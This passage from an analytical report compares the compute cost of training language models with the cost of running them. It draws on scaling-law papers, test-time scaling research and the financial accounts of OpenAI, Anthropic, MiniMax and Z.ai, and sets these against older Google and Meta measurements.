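The quality was almost the same, but the model trained on reasoning wrote much shorter reasoning. The savings at inference cover the extra $7.07 of training after about 171,000 sentences.

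Developers face a similar choice in pre-training. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, about 20 training tokens per parameter, does not account for inference. A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same quality, with more computation for training but less for each request. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) proposed adding the expected inference operations to the training operations to estimate how much use would justify the longer training.

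Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the best size for a given amount of use. They minimised the total number of operations for a model with N parameters:

operations = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × inference tokens

while holding the model's quality fixed. They measured quality by the training loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and took DeepMind's formula for it:

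loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.336 + 410.7 ÷ (training tokens)^0.283

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text, so many combinations of model size and amount of training text give the same loss. No general algebraic formula gives the cheapest combination once inference is included, so Sardana and colleagues found it numerically.

One of their examples is a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Solving the formula for a model with 7 billion parameters and the same loss gives these figures:

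| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Training operations | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Inference operations | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model saves 17%. Its savings at inference outweigh its extra training after about 600 billion inference tokens, or 2.1 billion requests of the average length they assume. With less use, a smaller change is best. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model that will process 100 billion inference tokens, they recommend training a 6-billion-parameter model on 18% more text. They generally advise training smaller models for longer when expecting about a billion requests or more.

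The case for small models looks stronger in dollars than in operations. Sardana and colleagues assume that GPUs reach 50% of their peak speed when training or reading a prompt, but only 1% when generating text. At 2 trillion inference tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model that follows the Chinchilla rule takes 1.3% more operations than the best alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more dollars than the cheapest one.

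The 1% figure is too pessimistic for a busy service. According to Erdil's formula for Llama 3 8B on an H100, it corresponds to a batch of only about three requests. Popular models run in much larger batches, so their true saving is probably between the two estimates.

A more serious problem is estimating how much the extra training text helps. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, even for the one small model they trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter, but in long runs it fell more slowly than DeepMind's formula predicts. They conclude that formulas fitted to ordinary runs overestimate the benefit of more text, but their recommended model sizes still depend on such a formula.

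With the coefficients they fitted to all their own runs, the example's 7-billion-parameter model would need about 2.4 trillion training tokens, almost twice as many as before. It would become cheaper than the larger model only after about 4.5 trillion inference tokens, and at 2 trillion it would cost 31% more. This result is rough because the coefficients are rounded and come from different data and smaller models. But the threshold is more than seven times the published one, so a developer close to the break-even point should not rely on the published figure.

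Many developers have gone far beyond the Chinchilla rule anyway. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

### Repeated attempts and reasoning

Sardana and colleagues take the number of inference tokens as given. Newer work treats it as another variable to choose, because a model can often do better by trying a problem several times or reasoning at length.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied repeated attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

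1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 27 attempts. A small model can make more attempts than a large one for the same number of operations, so making repeated attempts favours small models trained for a long time.

They tested the idea on 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. With one fixed budget for training and another for answering, a 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts per question, while a 901-million-parameter model could make one. The best small, long-trained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the small model scored 49.9% and a model 12 times its size scored 27.3%.

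The evidence is thin for models people actually use. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, and on three of the eight tasks every score was below 2%. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it suits tasks where software can recognise a correct answer, such as code with tests. The formula leaves out the cost of checking the answers.

Roberts and colleagues found that the small models kept their lead after fine-tuning, but that the best amount of pre-training was somewhat lower. This fits earlier findings that long-trained models are harder to fine-tune. Because their method has separate budgets for training and inference, a developer can use it to pick the best model for a given number of attempts, but not to predict when inference will overtake pre-training.

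Ellis-Mohr and colleagues consider reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The inference part of the total becomes 2 × N × tasks × tokens per task, so a model that uses ten times as many tokens per task breaks even after a tenth as many tasks. In Jungo and An's tests, switching on reasoning in the model that had not been trained to reason raised the cost of translation from 9 cents to $1.03, about 11-fold.

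The number of tokens per task also depends on how good the model is, so a smaller model is not always cheaper for hard tasks. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe reasoning as a search in which the model must apply a series of skills in the right order. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and at each step the model has a 50% chance of picking the right one and applying it correctly. It will take 20 steps on average. A better model with an 80% chance will take 12.5, so it could have 1.6 times as many parameters and still use no more operations.

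This theoretical model makes strong simplifications. For instance, it assumes that the search never loses progress after a mistake. The simple total also omits the computation for attention between tokens, which can be substantial in long reasoning.

### If the assumptions fail

All these calculations depend on a forecast of demand, because developers choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it. If nobody used the 7-billion-parameter model in Sardana and colleagues' example, the developer would have spent 16% more on training without saving anything on inference. If the model processed 10 trillion tokens, the developer would save 37% of the total. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, which favours the smaller model when demand is uncertain. With the less optimistic coefficients, however, the developer would spend 120% more on training, which makes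 the smaller model a much riskier choice.

Sardana and colleagues also assume that models of equal quality get equal use. As they acknowledge, a smaller model may attract more requests because it answers faster. The developer's total bill could then rise even though each request costs less.

Most of these comparisons also count only the final pre-training run. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments before the final runs added about 50% to the environmental impact of training, which would raise the break-even volume by half. At AI21's rough upper bound of 20 times the cost of a single run, BERT-Large would need 19 billion inferences, rather than 953 million, to break even.

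The cost of an inference also changes over a model's life. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost per unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. Suppose a service runs BERT-Large 25 million times a month, starting at HULK's prices. At a constant cost, inference would overtake pre-training after 38 months. If the cost kept falling at the cited rate, total inference spending would never exceed about $1,400, so it would never overtake pre-training. Traffic would have to grow by about 14% a month to keep monthly spending constant.

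## What company accounts show

Companies that both train and serve models can use their actual spending instead of forecasting demand, and some of their figures are now public. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai all spent more on research and development (R&D) than on inference. Only a small part of the R&D money paid for the final training runs that produced the released models.

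None of these accounts has a line for pre-training. Accountants sort spending by purpose, so the cost of serving customers normally goes under cost of revenue and the cost of developing new models under R&D.

The figures also vary in reliability. Outside accountants have audited some of them. Companies that sell shares to the public must file figures with a regulator or stock exchange and are liable for errors, but half-year figures are often unaudited. Leaked figures come from private company documents, which can include forecasts. The rest are analysts' estimates.

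| Company and period | R&D | Inference | R&D ÷ inference | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 | Leaked, partly forecast, partly estimated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $19.18 billion, including staff | $7.5 billion, all cost of revenue | 2.6 | Audited, then leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 | Leaked forecast, inference estimated |
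| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 | Filed |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 | Filed |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | More than $4.5 billion | Less than $3.0 billion | More than 1.5 | Total filed, split estimated |

Except for OpenAI in 2025, the R&D column covers only compute, meaning the cost of computing power.

### OpenAI in 2024

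Epoch AI pieced together OpenAI's 2024 spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times. Journalists had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September of that year, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts. The reports put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion.

The $1 billion was only part of the research cost, because OpenAI was spreading that cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and total spending on R&D compute $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion.

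Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. The result was about $0.5 billion, or 9.6% of R&D compute. Most of that was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based its estimate for this model on the likely size of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, which it had studied in satellite images:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
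| H100 GPUs | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Multiplying the low values of the three ranges gives $130 million, multiplying the high values gives $1.2 billion, and multiplying the geometric means gives about $390 million. GPT-4o, the other well-known language model from that period, was much cheaper. The middle of Epoch AI's range for it is 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $36 million at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation.

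The 9.6% figure is therefore rough, but it is safe to conclude that final runs were a minority of R&D compute. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, final runs would be only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

Inference cost OpenAI nearly four times as much as the final training runs, but only about a third as much as all R&D compute. At the average rate for 2024, inference spending took a little over three months to exceed the cost of the final runs. Training was the larger expense only if it includes the experiments.

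Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and OpenAI's $1.8 billion inference bill presumably excludes this use. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's inference bill may have been smaller than OpenAI's, since its versions reportedly bring in less revenue. If the two bills were equal, total inference spending would have been $3.6 billion, still less than OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

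### The 2025 accounts and free users

In June 2026 the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's accounts for 2025 public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes them as audited and adds that the Financial Times verified them. TechSpot lists these figures, in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| R&D | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
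| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

The 2024 column is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates. R&D spending was $2.8 billion more than the estimated cost of R&D compute, and the difference could cover salaries. Cost of revenue was $0.85 billion more than the estimated cost of inference, which could cover expenses such as customer support.

R&D includes salaries, so the 2025 ratio of 2.6 does not compare computing costs alone. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of its R&D spending to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power. If all of that went to computing, research compute cost at least 1.4 times the entire cost of revenue.

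The two reports give different net losses for OpenAI, nearly $39 billion in one and $60.4 billion in the other. Both give the same operating loss, and the R&D and inference figures are in that part of the accounts.

A bigger uncertainty is where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million subscribers, so roughly 94% of users pay nothing. A company could record this cost as a cost of revenue or, since free use attracts subscribers, as marketing. TechSpot's figures don't show which OpenAI does. In the most extreme case, the whole sales and marketing budget would be inference for free users. Inference would then total as much as $13.2 billion, which is less than R&D but more than the $10.59 billion that Microsoft received for R&D.

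The payments to Microsoft make that case unlikely. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs of $34 billion. That 81% is about $6.1 billion, and adding the R&D payments to Microsoft gives $16.7 billion, or 49% of total costs, so Microsoft can have received very little from the marketing budget. Unless other suppliers handled most of the free use, OpenAI must have recorded most of the cost of that use outside marketing, probably under cost of revenue.

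### Matching filings to released models

OpenAI might have been unusual in spending so little of its R&D compute on final training runs. Data from MiniMax and Z.ai can help test this. Both companies had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and most of their models are public, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost. Denain and Wu (2026) compared these estimates with the published spending for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

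A company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they matched spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they matched spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

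They converted each model's training operations into dollars with the usual formula, assuming prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. To combine these uncertainties, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random. Each draw used the same price and utilisation for all models, because Denain and Wu considered these to be mostly conditions of the market or the period. The middle results were:

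| Company | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. All three companies show the same pattern, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either Chinese company, which is good evidence that the pattern is common.

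The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure understates the remaining models' share, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing Hailuo.

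MiniMax's R&D total is also doubtful. The $141 million is for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's other figure, $142 million, is for only the last nine of those months. If both were right, MiniMax would have spent nothing on R&D in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in that quarter, the twelve-month total would be $189 million, and the final runs would make up about 17% of it.

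Z.ai's share is probably also too high, because its R&D figure covers only fees to outside computing suppliers, not work on machines it owns or leases.

Denain and Wu give inconsistent utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and learns from scores. The main text assumes 5% to 20% and the appendix 1% to 10%. At the geometric mean of each range, reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's assumption as under the main text's.

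These figures are also shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations may be higher. GPUs often sit idle between experiments or run jobs that fail, while developers keep them busy during a final run. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilisation and the rest of its R&D 15%, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would have bought 17.5% of the operations.

Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's high share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and MiniMax's share is so uncertain that even the one supporting case is weak.

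### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025

Epoch AI also compared R&D compute with inference at three companies. The filings of MiniMax and Z.ai gave both amounts. For Anthropic, The Information had reported forecasts from December 2025 of $4.1 billion for training models, $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, so Epoch AI calculated inference as:

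$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

This estimate assumes that Anthropic's cost of revenue is entirely inference spending. The true figure would be lower if cost of revenue included other expenses, and higher if it left out the cost of serving free users.

Anthropic spent 1.5 times as much on R&D compute as on inference, MiniMax 3.7 times and Z.ai 20 times. The ratio partly reflects how many customers a company has. Z.ai had only $27 million in revenue over six months, so it had little inference to pay for, but it still had to develop its models. OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern well, because it had the most revenue but a higher ratio than Anthropic.

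MiniMax and Z.ai also let people download many of their models. Those users pay for their own inference, so the companies' accounts don't include it. A popular open-weight model could therefore cost far more to run than to develop, even if its developer's accounts don't show this.

At its nine-month rate, MiniMax would spend about $51 million a year on inference, more than the estimated $32 million for its final training runs. Z.ai would spend about $18 million a year on inference, less than the estimated $27 million for its final runs.

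### Anthropic's share filing

Anthropic's public filing for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. According to its cover, the information is "not complete and may be changed". The filing lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

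*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that compute went to R&D and less than a third, or under $3.0 billion, went to serving customers. The share for customers is an estimate, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or the reporter made it, so it deserves less weight than the total.

The profit margin in Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, offers a rough check on Downing's "less than a third". If the margin applies to the first half and counts only the cost of serving customers, that cost would be 15% of revenue, or $2.4 billion. This is 27% of the compute bill, which agrees with Downing's figure. But companies define margins differently, and this one may exclude some inference costs.

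If the split is right, serving customers has become much cheaper relative to revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it spent less than 19 cents. Better software, higher prices or a different definition of inference could each explain part of the change.

The figures for total compute are firmer and show a similar fall. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the filing, gives the amounts for the first two quarters in the table. For the third quarter, the revenue is the figure Anthropic showed investors, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, gives the compute share.

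| Quarter | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $376 million | $2.51 | $0.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $0.48 | $5.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.8 billion | $0.58 | $9.7 billion |

The last column is the product of the two before it. These amounts combine R&D and inference, so the rise in the latest quarter could have come from either.

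### Comparing different generations of models

A company's annual accounts show R&D for future models alongside inference on existing ones, so R&D looks large relative to inference when the company is growing quickly. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

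Suppose a company develops each model in one year and serves it in the next, and each model costs as much to serve as it did to develop. If spending quadruples every year, the company might pay $1 billion to serve its current model and $4 billion to develop the next one. Its accounts would show R&D spending at four times inference spending, even though the two are equal for every model. If the delay between developing and serving a model were six months instead of a year, R&D spending would be twice inference spending.

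Ratios of 1.5 to 4 are therefore compatible with models that eventually cost as much to run as to develop. They do not prove that this happens, because a company may replace a model before spending as much on inference as it did on development. Finding out would require each model's development cost and lifetime inference cost, which none of these accounts reports.

### How much R&D is pre-training

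OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. At most about $480 million of that, or 7%, went to pre-training the models it released, because Epoch AI's figure for final training runs also includes post-training. Inference accounted for 26%, and the rest of R&D for the remaining two-thirds. Some experiments are small pre-training runs, so pre-training of all kinds could have accounted for more than 7%.

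Much of the other research consists of running models. Developers make synthetic data by having an existing model write text, which they use to train another model. Researchers also run each new version of a model on tests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely.

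Writing the answers can take most of the time. At the usual two operations per parameter for generation and six for training, with utilisations of 5% and 35%, the calculation is:

generation's share of GPU time = (2 ÷ 5) ÷ (2 ÷ 5 + 6 ÷ 35) = 70%

In this example, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but 70% of the GPU-hours, and therefore 70% of the rent. Overall utilisation is 14%, within the 5% to 20% range given in Denain and Wu's main text.

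Accountants count the compute used to generate text as R&D when its purpose is to develop a model. If OpenAI used just under a third of its R&D compute in 2024 this way, that would be $1.6 billion. Adding the $1.8 billion for serving users would bring the total for running models to $3.4 billion, half of OpenAI's compute spending. OpenAI has not published this split, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

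### Google and Meta

Google and Meta had earlier reported the opposite balance, with inference taking the larger share. In 2022, David Patterson and colleagues at Google reported that inference used about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy and training two-fifths, based on measurements from one week in April of each year from 2019 to 2021. The same year, researchers at Meta led by Carole-Jean Wu reported that roughly 10% of the power capacity of the company's AI infrastructure went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference.

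Google's figures are shares of electricity used, and Meta's are shares of the power its equipment could draw, while the newer figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are shares of money spent. An idle GPU costs as much to rent as a busy one but uses less electricity. Research GPUs are probably idle more of the time than inference GPUs, so inference should have a larger share of energy than of spending.

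This effect is too small to explain the whole difference. Inference would have to use about four times as much electricity per dollar as R&D to turn OpenAI's 2024 split into Google's.

The companies' products are a better explanation. In those years, most of Google's and Meta's machine learning supported services that already had billions of users, such as search, translation, and the ranking of posts and advertisements. Meta's models made trillions of predictions a day. Developing these models took little computing relative to how heavily the companies used them. The measurements also predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and the much larger training budgets that followed.

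Meta's categories do not match Epoch AI's either. Meta has to retrain its recommendation models regularly on new data, which counts as training even when it produces no new product. The 20% for training is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's final runs, and the 10% for experiments excludes much of what OpenAI counts as R&D.
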